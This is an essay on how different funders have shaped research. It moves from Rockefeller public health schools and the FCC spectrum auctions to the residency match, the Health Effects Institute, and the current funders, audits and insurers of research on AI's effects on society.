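From 1909 a Rockefeller charity tried to rid the southern United States of hookworm, a parasite that causes anaemia. It expected help from local health officers, but most were doctors with private practices and little interest in the campaign. Wickliffe Rose, who ran it, concluded that disease control needed a full-time profession of its own. *The Education of Public Health Professionals in the 20th Century* (Fee, 2003) reports that 11 public health representatives and nine Rockefeller trustees and officers spent 16 October 1914 planning how to train such a profession.

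Rose wanted a central research school linked to simpler schools in every state, which would run short courses for working health officers. William Welch of Johns Hopkins University was supposed to write up the plan with him, but produced his own version so late that Rose had no time to review it. The Welch–Rose report of 1915 therefore proposed an "institute of hygiene" devoted mainly to science, and left out nearly all of what Rose had planned for state schools and practical courses.

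The choice of university followed the same preference. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, surveyors compared four candidates and found that Columbia, Harvard and Pennsylvania had better supporting departments than Johns Hopkins and were in cities with strong health departments. They still chose Johns Hopkins unanimously because of its medical school, where the professors worked full-time.

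The Rockefeller Foundation first gave $267,000 to what is now the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in 1916, according to the school's *Our First Century*. In 1922 it gave $6 million to make the school permanent, according to The Press' *School of Hygiene* (1922), and by 1947 its contributions had reached $8 million. The Harvard Crimson's *An Ounce of Prevention* announced an endowment for Harvard's school that would eventually exceed $2 million. The foundation says it also helped establish schools in 21 cities abroad, from London to São Paulo, over two decades at a cost of more than $25 million.

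Johns Hopkins used some of this money to set up the world's first university department of epidemiology. Wade Hampton Frost took its chair in 1919. As *A box, a trough and marbles* describes, he admitted the field was only "provisionally defined", and he had to work out what it could contribute that existing departments could not.

The department's contributions included an epidemic model that Frost and the statistician Lowell Reed devised for their students. The model assumes that in each period a susceptible person has probability p of catching a disease from any one current case. The chance of escaping all C cases is (1 − p)ᶜ, so the expected number of new cases among S susceptible people is S × [1 − (1 − p)ᶜ]. If p is 2 percent, one case among 100 susceptible people causes two new cases on average, and the outbreak tends to grow. Among 40 susceptible people, one case causes an average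 of 0.8 new cases, and the outbreak tends to die out while many people could still catch the disease. No health department had asked for this theory, and Frost and Reed never published it themselves, but later epidemiologists built on it.

The Rockefeller Foundation funded practical public health schools as well as laboratory-based ones. Fee and Bu's *Models of public health education* describes two of the practical schools. In Peking, John Grant opened a health station in 1925 for a district of almost 100,000 people and treated it as the equivalent of a teaching hospital. In Zagreb, Andrija Stampar's school held health seminars for villagers that lasted several months. Because the same foundation paid for these schools and the laboratory-based ones, the differences probably came from their directors and local needs.

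### Fee's "divorce" between theory and practice

Large-scale public health training in the United States began with the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave states money for public health and required them to set minimum qualifications for the staff they hired with it. States also received money for training, and by 1938 more than 4,000 people, including about 1,000 doctors, had used it. In 1936, ten schools offered public health degrees or certificates that required at least a year's residence. By 1939, 45 institutions were awarding 18 qualifications, some after only a few weeks. Harvard's faculty refused to offer short courses and raised its admission standards, but most of the growth was in practical subjects, and many schools sent students to train in local communities.

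After the Second World War, federal health funding shifted towards medical research. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from $180,000 in 1945 to $400 million in 1960, while federal grants to state health programmes fell from $45 million in 1950 to $33 million in 1959. The 11 accredited schools of public health in 1950 were overcrowded and short of teachers, and funders offered them little money for teaching.

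*Divorce between theory and practice* (Fee, 2008) describes how research grants then changed the schools. Schools that could not afford more teachers used research grants to pay for them, and these teachers split their time between teaching and research. Departments that won grants hired more people, published more papers and won more grants. Departments devoted to teaching or to work with health agencies stayed the same size or shrank, however useful they were. This could happen without anyone deciding that practice mattered less, because the grants went to research and the schools had few other ways to grow.

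The University of North Carolina is a good test of this explanation because its dean, Edward McGavran, strongly favoured practice. For two years in the early 1950s, all his staff and students spent one day a week at four field centres within 50 miles of the school. The programme ended when the university would not pay to continue it. Biostatistics, parasitology and epidemiology grew with outside money, while the mental health department shrank to one member and then none. In a later review, the school complained of departments "worshiping the idols in Washington and Bethesda", where the NIH has its headquarters.

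At Johns Hopkins, grants from a polio charity came to dominate the epidemiology department. The work they funded helped make a vaccine possible, but the department's field district, where researchers had surveyed about 100,000 Baltimore residents every three years, closed in the early 1950s. In 1958 a committee recommended dropping the school's practical master's degree and focusing on doctoral students, who could contribute to research.

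The number of students fell by half between 1947 and 1957. In 1958 Congress responded to the shortage of trained staff by authorising $1 million a year in emergency grants to the schools. The Hill–Rhodes Act of 1960 then provided $1 million a year for the schools and $2 million a year for training projects. Between 1960 and 1964 applications and the schools' average income more than doubled, and the number of teachers rose by half. However, many new graduates went to federal and international agencies or into medical administration, and the gap between the schools and local health departments remained.

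Fee's evidence comes from the histories of particular schools and includes no measure of how well health departments performed. Grants were not the only reason schools moved away from practice. Welch had already steered the first school towards research, and health departments paid badly. In 1947 a placement service listed 688 vacancies and only 164 candidates. Even so, the change between the 1930s and the 1950s is hard to explain without the grants. The schools moved closer to practice when training money came through the states, and away from it when money came through research committees, even under a dean who tried to prevent this.

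The grants were probably a success for epidemiology as a technical field. They paid for methods, doctoral students and people able to review one another's work. Public health practice suffered, although the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service still offered one route into fieldwork. The schools also became vulnerable to cuts by a single funder. In 1973 President Nixon proposed ending federal support for them, and some deans doubted their schools would survive. The government eventually restored part of the money.

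### Thirty years of auction and matching theory

Market design had no large client in its early decades. William Vickrey, a professor at Columbia University, published a theory of auctions in 1961. In one design he analysed, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth $100 to a bidder. Bidding $90 would not lower the price, which depends on someone else's bid, but would lose the licence to a rival who bid $95. Bidding $110 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid was between $100 and $110, and the bidder would then pay more than the licence was worth. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding what the licence is worth to them, whatever the others do.

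David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published their matching procedure a year later in a mathematics journal. Gale worked at Brown University with support from the Office of Naval Research, and Shapley was at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that relied heavily on Air Force money. Neither military funder had an obvious use for a theory of college admissions and marriage.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's general funder of basic research, became important as auction theory developed. Its economics grants typically paid for summer salaries, graduate assistants and workshops, while universities paid regular salaries. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber published a theory of auctions in which bidders are unsure what an item is worth and each knows something the others don't, as when oil companies bid for the same tract. They showed that, under certain assumptions,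 an open auction with rising prices brings in at least as much on average as sealed bids, because bidders learn from one another's behaviour and have less reason to hold back for fear of overpaying. Milgrom and Weber acknowledged grants from the NSF and the Office of Naval Research. In 1994 their result was one of the arguments for open bidding at the FCC.

The same agencies also paid for a great deal of economic theory that nobody has used, so this history makes basic funding look more farsighted than it was. Practice also sometimes came before theory. The organisation that matches new American doctors with hospitals adopted its own procedure in the early 1950s without help from economists, and in 1984 Alvin Roth showed that it was essentially equivalent to Gale and Shapley's. But three decades of funding did produce a group of people who could analyse an unfamiliar market quickly when the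 FCC and the doctors' match asked for help in the 1990s.

Long-term funding was still useful after the field had clients. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation supported a decade of work on software for market experiments at the California Institute of Technology, where economists had tested designs for the FCC. One of them, John Ledyard, compares the software to a large telescope that astronomers can use for many different projects (Fesenmaier, 2015, *The Science of Economics*). Charles Plott designed and tested an auction of natural rubber for the United Nations, but other experiments had no client. In one of these, Thomas Palfrey let participants trade votes and found that whoever cared most about the outcome tended to buy a majority and become, in effect, a dictator.

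Leeat Yariv and colleagues compared a central matching procedure with a market in which people made offers freely. The market reached a stable matching, the kind Gale and Shapley's procedure is designed to produce, nearly twice as often as the central procedure. Theory had not predicted this, and a client that had just bought a central matching system would have had little reason to pay for the experiment.

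### Agency and foundation grants in environmental science

Environmental science received both government and foundation money in the late 1990s. Congress gave the EPA $49.6 million for research on airborne particles in 1998 alone. In 1999 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave four West Coast universities about $18 million over five years to study coastal ecosystems, in a partnership called PISCO.

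The EPA funded research on questions that regulators had already asked, while PISCO's scientists could survey kelp forests and rocky shores for years without knowing who would use the results. California passed a law calling for a network of marine protected areas the same year PISCO began, and the surveys later helped planners choose sites and judge how well the protected areas worked. If the law had failed, the surveys would still have had scientific value, but they might have had little effect on the coast.

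### Who pays for society-level questions about AI

Few of AI's wealthy funders define their programmes in terms of society-level alignment. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, ran a call until January 2026 for proposals on six subjects in AI governance, including law, international agreements and threat analysis. Its *Request for Proposals* limited the call to catastrophic risks, so an applicant studying a gradual loss of human influence would have had to argue that it could end in catastrophe. A second call, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), covered AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, and excluded proposals that only built new AI tools.

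The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has the most relevant large programme. In May 2026 it committed an initial $250 million to studying and preparing for AI's effects on the economy. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba want to know whether the gains from AI go to workers, firms, consumers, governments or owners of capital. They propose better labour statistics worldwide and economic simulations with many AI agents, which would supply some of the continuous public data that AI research lacks. But the $250 million must also cover help for displaced workers and trials of new ways to share wealth, and Siddarth and Zaremba do not say how much each will receive.

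Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, that supports work on democracy, jobs, education, culture and security. Schmidt Sciences funds individual researchers through its AI2050 programme, which starts from the question of what would have to go right for AI to benefit society by 2050. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. The British government has offered grants for "systemic AI safety", which covers the effects of AI on infrastructure and society as well as on individual users.

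The table is current as of December 2026. It includes the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, described in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), because the fund's name could suggest that it funds research.

| Funder and programme | Amount | Period | What it pays for | How much is research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant | Call closed January 2026 | Research, training and general support for organisations | A large part, alongside policy work |
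| Coefficient Giving, AI and global health | $10–30 million | Applications until August 2026 | Research, policy, implementation and field-building | Part |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | $250 million at first | From May 2026 | Measurement, support for workers, new economic institutions | Part; no published split |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million | 2026 round | 163 US non-profits in community services, the arts and journalism | Very little |
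| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from 2025 | Research, advocacy and public projects | Part |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI2050 | $18 million | Awards of November 2025 | Researchers' own projects | Nearly all |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million founding gift | Since 2021 | Research grants and doctoral fellowships | Most |
| UK systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Announced in 2024 | Projects at universities and other organisations | Nearly all |

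The last three rows, where most of the money clearly goes to research, total roughly $45 million, and not all of that concerns society as a whole. Humanity AI and the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme have $750 million between them, but they could spend most of it on other things and still keep their promises.

Other large commitments go to neighbouring subjects. The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year on medicine, the economy, communities and what it calls AI resilience. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* uses the term to cover engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, model safety and effects on young people. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for life-science datasets that any researcher can use. The Rockefeller Foundation has joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million scheme to help cities use AI in public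 services. The scheme may well improve those services, but it will not necessarily measure whether officials still make the decisions.

How a gift is structured matters as much as its size. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Johns Hopkins $6 million in 1922, which it converts to about $86 million in recent dollars. Several of today's funders could afford that, but the gift was an endowment, so Frost's successors could plan decades ahead. Coefficient Giving usually starts with one or two years of support, less time than a doctorate takes, and generally discourages proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. This caution is reasonable when a funder cannot yet tell good work from bad, but it would also have ruled out something like the Johns Hopkins school.

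### Degrees, fellowships and posts

A student who wants to work on these questions can already train in related fields. Carnegie Mellon University offers a doctorate in societal computing, and Cambridge offers a master's degree in AI ethics and society. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports doctoral students, and the Centre for the Governance of AI runs fellowships of a few months for researchers entering AI policy. These programmes do not share a core course, for example on measuring human influence over an institution, so their graduates might use different methods on the same data.

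Technical AI safety has a more developed training route. MATS, a fellowship programme, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes one stream in which fellows learn to investigate grants, interview experts and help write calls for proposals. Training future funders as well as researchers could speed up a field's growth, since a funder who cannot judge proposals has to rely on reputation.

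Some of the most relevant permanent posts are inside AI companies. An economics team at Anthropic has built a model of AI's possible effects on American jobs, growth and unemployment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own forecasts of AI capabilities and see the economy the model predicts. A university economist would have trouble getting the same access to data on how people use Claude. But the company decides whether the posts continue, and a researcher who leaves may lose access to the data.

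### Money made from AI

Much of the long-term funding depends on the industry whose effects researchers would study. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares ($140.2 billion) and rights to more shares ($26.8 billion), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1 percent fall in the value of these holdings would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion. It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and has since approved far more, with $1 billion in grants over the past eight months, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

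Others have looser ties. Coefficient Giving's main partner, Good Ventures, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, who set up Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, used to run Google. Such funders may understand the technology better than most philanthropists, and many have paid for research on its dangers when few others would. Their ties to the industry don't prove that they influence the results of the research they fund.

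The simplest protection is a promise not to interfere with findings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), when OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children in November 2026, the teams kept control of their conclusions and could publish negative or inconclusive results. Such a promise only protects research that someone has already chosen to do. In Fee's history, the NIH did not need to dictate findings to change the schools, because it changed them through the subjects and kinds of work it was willing to support. An AI funder could do the same without meaning to. A foundation that owns shares in an AI company might pay for research on retraining workers but never receive a proposal on whether the company has too much influence over governments, because applicants assume the foundation would reject it.

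Inviting criticism can help with this. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects, partly to challenge proposals the company had published in April, but the critics were still responding to the company's list of ideas. Humanity AI's older members, Ford and MacArthur, are freer to choose other ideas because their fortunes were made long before modern AI. Their endowments still hold shares, so a collapse in AI stocks would shrink them somewhat. The OpenAI Foundation would lose much more, probably while AI companies were cutting their own research jobs.

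## Clients who pay for answers

A client usually finds out whether results are useful sooner than a foundation does, because it buys an answer in order to act on it. A foundation can support a subject for ten years without finding out. For example, a government that must sell radio licences by July needs auction rules by spring, so it pays specialists to write them. When the auction is held, the government and the public can see how well the rules work.

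Some governments' auctions had embarrassing results. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe a New Zealand sale in the early 1990s that used Vickrey's second-price rule but set no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing because no one else bid. Australia's 1993 sale of satellite television licences required no deposit, and an unknown bidder beat the large broadcasters and then defaulted. The resales that followed delayed pay television by nearly a year. The FCC, which held its first auction in 1994, made every bidder pay a deposit.

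### How the FCC's auction took shape

In September 1993 the FCC proposed selling licences for mobile phones and pagers one region at a time. A company that wanted the whole country would first submit a sealed bid, and would win unless the regional bids added up to more.

This plan had a weakness that economists call the threshold problem. Suppose a national company bids $10 million for two regions, and two local companies value their own regions at $6 million each. The local companies could win by bidding $5.5 million each, but each would rather bid $4.5 million and let the other make up the difference. If both try this, their bids total only $9 million and the licences go to the national company, which values them less.

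After the proposal came out, telephone companies hired theorists, and the FCC then hired John McMillan. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson worked for Pacific Bell, a regional company in California; Preston McAfee for AirTouch; and Peter Cramton for MCI, a long-distance company. According to McAfee and colleagues, most of the economists at first favoured selling the licences in sequence. They could not agree on the order, though, because each one suited some companies better than others.

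Milgrom writes in *Auction Research Evolving* (2021) that published theory offered little help with the detailed choices. His model was the silent auction that charities hold, where all the items are on tables at once and people write rising bids on a sheet beside each one. A bidder who finds one item too expensive can switch to another. However, some people wait until the last few seconds to bid so that nobody has time to respond.

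Milgrom and Wilson dealt with this by having everyone bid in rounds and see each round's results before the next. Bidding would stay open on every licence until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. McAfee's rival design closed bidding on each licence separately, after several rounds without a new bid on it, which could force a bidder to decide too early whether to switch to a substitute.

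Bidding in rounds also gave every bidder a reason to wait and see what the others would pay, and if they all waited, nobody would bid. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist, told the Technology Policy Institute that a question he asked Milgrom led to the solution, the activity rule. In each round, a bidder must either already hold the highest bid or make a new one on a set share of the licences it hopes to win.

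Under a 50 percent rule, a bidder seeking 12 licences must be active on at least six. If it is active on only five, it can compete for no more than ten from then on. The first auctions raised the required share in stages from 33 to 67 to 100 percent, so this bidder would have had to be active on four, then eight, then all 12.

The share has to rise because prices can stall when it is low. Suppose ten licences are for sale under a 50 percent rule, and the bidders want 20 between them. They can all satisfy the rule by holding the ten highest bids, so nobody has to bid again even though demand is twice the supply. At 100 percent, those ten bids keep the bidders eligible for only ten licences, and anyone who wants more must keep bidding.

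The designers also had to decide how much each new bid must exceed the last. Small steps would make the auction longer, but large steps could leave a licence with a bidder who didn't value it most. Milgrom argued that large steps do less damage than they seem to. A 10 percent step causes a mistake only when the two highest values are within about 10 percent of each other, and the mistake then loses at most about 10 percent of the licence's value. If the chance of such a close contest is about 10 percent, the expected loss is about 1 percent. Halving the step would cut the loss to about a quarter of a percent but roughly double the length of the auction. Most of the economists accepted the argument. The FCC was warier, and made the steps larger when there was more bidding.

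Critics said the design was too complicated to run, so Milgrom had it programmed in spreadsheets, with one for each bidder and one for the auctioneer. Pacific Bell also paid for a laboratory comparison with the FCC's original plan. Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) bid for licences that they could resell to the experimenters at set prices, so the experimenters knew who ought to win. Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses* gives the results:

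| Design | National bidder won when it valued the licences most | National bidder won when regional bidders valued them more |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's original plan | 92% | 53% |
| Milgrom and Wilson's design | 88% | 0% |

The FCC chose the simultaneous design on 8 March 1994. Caltech researchers then tested the FCC's own software and hired students to look for ways to derail an auction, such as withdrawing and then bidding again. The first sale, in July, lasted five days and raised $617 million for ten licences, according to *Money Out of Thin Air*. By 1996 the FCC had held seven auctions and raised about $20 billion.

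Revenue was easy to measure, but Congress had also asked for efficient use of the spectrum, which was harder to judge because outsiders don't know what a licence is worth to a company. Researchers therefore looked for indirect signs of efficiency. They found that similar licences sold for similar prices, few were resold in the following years, and prices rose much as they had in laboratory auctions known to be efficient. In *Synergies in Wireless Telephony*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (1997) found that winners often assembled neighbouring licences. But Fox and Bajari later estimated that in the 1995–96 sale, where NextWave was the largest winner, the allocation would have been 48 percent more efficient if the spectrum had been sold as four large regional licences.

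The FCC could also correct its rules between sales. In the first auction, it offered a 25 percent discount to small firms and firms owned by women or minorities, and none of them won a licence. It raised the discount to 40 percent in the next auction, and they won every licence eligible for it. McAfee and colleagues caution that bidders also had more time to prepare for the second auction, and that some of the winners seem to have formed to get the discount.

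The commission also produced new theory. Australian regulators came to Washington proposing to sell spectrum in tiny pieces that companies could combine as they liked, which made Milgrom realise how little anyone knew about when the new auction would work. In 2000 he showed that the auction comes close to an efficient result if bidders bid straightforwardly and the licences are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of some never makes a bidder want fewer of the others. Licences for northern and southern California are not substitutes for a company that needs both. A client's sale had therefore given later designers a well-defined problem to work on.

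### Whether the companies bought the result

McAfee and colleagues claim that the academics put the public interest first, even though companies paid most of them. They also credit Reed Hundt with resisting capture. Their account is some evidence because they were there, but they cite no documents for the claim about their colleagues. They also describe self-interested lobbying by MCI, the only major telephone company without spectrum, which pressed for a national licence.

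Edward Nik-Khah argues that commercial funding determined the design of the FCC's spectrum auctions. In Nik-Khah's account, telephone companies hired theorists to argue for rules that would suit them, and the design came out of this contest rather than from game theory or the goals Congress had set. The evidence is mainly the FCC's public record, which shows who employed each economist and what each one recommended. Nik-Khah also points to later events, including bankruptcies among smaller winning bidders.

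Kwerel's recollection supports part of this. He admired Milgrom and had good reason to praise the process, yet he told the Technology Policy Institute that the economists held different views in "representing their particular client's interests". The corporate connections are also suggestive, since Pacific Bell and AirTouch, whose advisers proposed the two simultaneous designs, had the same parent company until 1994.

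Pacific Bell's laboratory test shows how funding can influence a decision without anyone falsifying anything. The FCC's plan often gave licences to national bidders that valued them less, and Pacific Bell, as a regional company, had good reason to expose that. Under the new design, national bidders still lost 12 percent of the time when they should have won, and all of the mistakes favoured regional bidders. The findings may be entirely correct, and the new design was better overall. But Pacific Bell chose which comparison to pay for, and would have had little reason to pay for a test of a design that helped MCI.

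Theory alone could not have settled the auction's design. Alexandrova and Northcott note that it gave reasons for and against several of the choices. Open bidding, for example, reduces the fear of overpaying but makes collusion easier, and no model described the whole auction. In the laboratory, some bidders stayed in only to drive up a rival's price, which theory had not predicted, and changing one rule altered the effects of others. Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that testing complete sets of rules did more than theory to justify the final design. This leaves more room for commercial influence than McAfee and colleagues allow, because somebody had to choose among designs that theory could not rank. It also weakens Nik-Khah's case, because a company's favoured design could fail in front of the FCC.

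The claim that academics resisted their clients concerns advice on the auction rules, but many of the same economists then advised companies on how to bid. In that work, a client's interest in paying less conflicts with the public's interest in revenue. Paul Klemperer, an auction theorist, reports that Pacific Telephone hired a prominent colleague of his to give its rivals seminars on the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The lesson was true, and it gave rivals a reason not to bid against a company that knew California better than they did.

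Bidders also learned to use the open rounds to send messages. In the large sale that began in December 1994, American Portable Telecommunications bid repeatedly against AT&T for the Washington licence, and the price rose from $130 million to $212 million. It was apparently showing another rival, WirelessCo, that it could also drive up the prices of licences WirelessCo wanted. Concealing bidders' identities makes such threats harder, and McAfee and colleagues recommend it as one of the lessons of the first 70 auctions.

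Clients also kept paying for advice on rules. According to *Experience of Peter Cramton Advising Bidders in Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton's work for T-Mobile before a 2006 auction included developing a rule on what information bidders would see. The FCC adopted the rule, and T-Mobile was the main winner, spending $4.2 billion.

Commercial money influenced which designs the FCC considered, but it probably did not dictate the choice. The companies wanted different things, so their experts had reason to expose one another's weak arguments, and the FCC had its own adviser. This protection disappears when all the clients want the same thing. No telephone company had a reason to hire a theorist to argue for people who would later pay phone bills, or for firms that did not yet exist.

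### The residency match

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which places new American doctors in hospital training posts, hired an economist because many medical students had come to believe by the mid-1990s that its algorithm favoured hospitals.

Their suspicion had a basis in theory. Suppose Ann prefers City Hospital and Ben prefers Lakeside, while City prefers Ben and Lakeside prefers Ann. If the hospitals propose, they get their first choices, and Ann and Ben get their second. If the applicants propose, they get their first choices, and the hospitals get their second. Both results are stable, because no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, so who benefits depends on which side proposes.

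The American Medical Student Association and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, called for a new algorithm or more honest advice to applicants. In autumn 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned Alvin Roth to design an algorithm in which applicants propose, and to compare it with the old one. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, call the situation a crisis of confidence, which mattered because the match only works if people use it. Before the match existed, hospitals competed by hiring earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s students were typically signing contracts two years before they started work.

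The simple theory did not cover the real match. About 4 percent of applicants applied as couples who needed two jobs near each other, and others needed a first-year post to go with a second-year one. With complications like these, a stable matching may not exist. Roth and Elliott Peranson therefore ran both algorithms on the lists applicants and hospitals had submitted in five earlier years.

In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) found that the change would have given a different post to fewer than one applicant in 1,000, or at most a few dozen of the more than 20,000 who applied each year. Most of those affected did better when applicants proposed. About 0.5 percent of hospital programmes would have had a different result.

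Roth and Peranson also tested whether strategic lists could explain the similar results. If applicants had learned to leave out posts they could not get, the two algorithms would give similar results even if the old one was badly biased. The test used simulated markets where everyone's true preferences were known. With more than 10,000 posts and 15 choices per applicant, fewer than 0.1 percent of applicants got a different post depending on the algorithm. In a market of about 100 posts with up to ten choices each, about 2 percent did. Applicants can attend only a few interviews, and in a large market this leaves very little room for more than one stable result.

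Roth and Peranson ran the simulations to explain the small effect, without a commission from the NRMP. The National Science Foundation paid for part of their wider work. Roth and Peranson also called for an "engineering" literature, so that designers could learn from one another's practical experience as bridge builders do.

Peranson had a possible conflict of interest. He worked for a company that supplied matching services, and he had defended the existing algorithm in print before the study found that it did little harm. But others could check the method, and the simulations gave an independent reason to expect the same result. Despite the finding of little harm, the board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998. The change brought a small improvement for applicants and gave the board a credible answer to its critics, which was probably more valuable.

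The study compared two algorithms, as the board had asked, but did not examine whether a central match holds down young doctors' pay. A group of doctors sued in 2002, claiming that the match did hold down pay, and in 2004 Congress passed a law that protected it from such antitrust claims. An organisation that runs a market has little reason to pay for research into whether the market should exist in that form.

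### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

Vehicle makers and government regulators both pay for air pollution research, and each group has long distrusted studies funded by the other. In 1980 the two sides created the Health Effects Institute in Boston to fund research jointly. The EPA and the vehicle industry each provide about half of its core budget.

Neither of them chooses the projects or edits the results. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews each finished study. The institute publishes the results with the reviewers' comments, whichever side they help, and does not recommend policies.

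Its best-known test concerned the Six Cities study, which Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published in 1993. They had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the city with the most polluted air, Steubenville in Ohio, was 1.26 times the rate in the city with the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.08 to 1.47, so chance was an unlikely explanation. But the study compared only six cities, and something other than air pollution might have raised the death rate in Steubenville.

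The study became politically important when the EPA relied on it for the 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to publish the records, but Harvard agreed to let the Health Effects Institute organise an independent reanalysis.

The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. The team first checked a sample of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations and got a ratio of 1.28. It also tested alternative statistical models and explanations. The link between pollution and death remained, but it was stronger among people with less education, a new finding for later researchers to explain.

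The reanalysis appeared in 2000, too late for the 1997 decision but in time for the next review. It did not satisfy everyone, and in January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public. A court threw the rule out within weeks. Still, the institute had given critics a chance to find mistakes without revealing participants' private data, and industry could not easily dismiss the result because it helped fund the institute.

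Joint funding works here because each side needs results that the other will accept. The EPA has to defend its limits in court, and vehicle makers have to meet them. If the EPA had no power to regulate exhaust, the companies would have much less reason to pay for half of the research.

### AI companies and the auditors they hire

AI developers are the largest direct buyers of research on how people use their products. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ economists and social scientists, and some of their studies, such as one on disempowerment in Claude conversations, cover harms that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. A developer might pay for such work out of concern, to prepare for regulation or to improve its reputation. It has less reason to study the combined effects of its products and other developers' products, since it can change only its own.

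A client may also dislike what it learns. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after warning colleagues of a tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. It also reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI. OpenAI disputed this and said its economic research had grown in scope. We can't tell from one departure how common the problem is. But a company that pays for research, owns the data and decides what to publish is under none of the restraints that the Health Effects Institute places on its funders.

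Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates outside demand for audits by requiring very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent one at least once a year. The audit covers, among other duties, their assessments of risks to elections and public debate. The auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the previous year, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. If the audit is not positive, the company must respond to the recommendations within a month.

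These rules reduce the temptation to please a client but do not remove it, because the platform still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next time. The larger problem is that the platform needs an opinion that it has complied with the law, and an auditor can give one without finding out whether public debate has become worse. The first audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, came mostly from large accounting and consulting firms.

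New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. The main measure is an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

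Few employers appear to have bought audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry great weight in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted report is exempt or ignoring the law.

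Weak enforcement made this worse, because a mandate creates paying clients only if companies expect someone to notice when they don't comply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

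Even if every employer complied fully, the audits would miss one kind of harm. Suppose ten employers make their decisions independently and each rejects half of its applicants. A person who applies to all ten has about one chance in 1,000 of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same tool and it scores the person the same way each time, the chance is one in two. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, and every impact ratio could be a perfect 1.0. The harm arises because the employers chose the same supplier, and no single employer has a reason to pay an auditor to look for it.

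### Insurers, public purchasers and parties to lawsuits

Insurers have a financial reason to care about failures that affect many policyholders at once. If the same model gives bad advice to thousands of policyholders, the claims arrive together, and an insurer that priced each policy separately could run out of money. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not with one AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

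Insurers have begun both to study AI risks and to refuse to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Specialist firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company instead test AI systems before offering cover. This testing gives evaluators paid work and could create a record of which tests predict claims, something few AI evaluations have.

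American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it now crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Insurers could fund a similar body for AI, but it would study losses that someone can claim, such as a wrong diagnosis or a leaked database. It would not study how a population gradually loses influence over its government, because no policy covers that loss and there is no date of loss or sum to recover.

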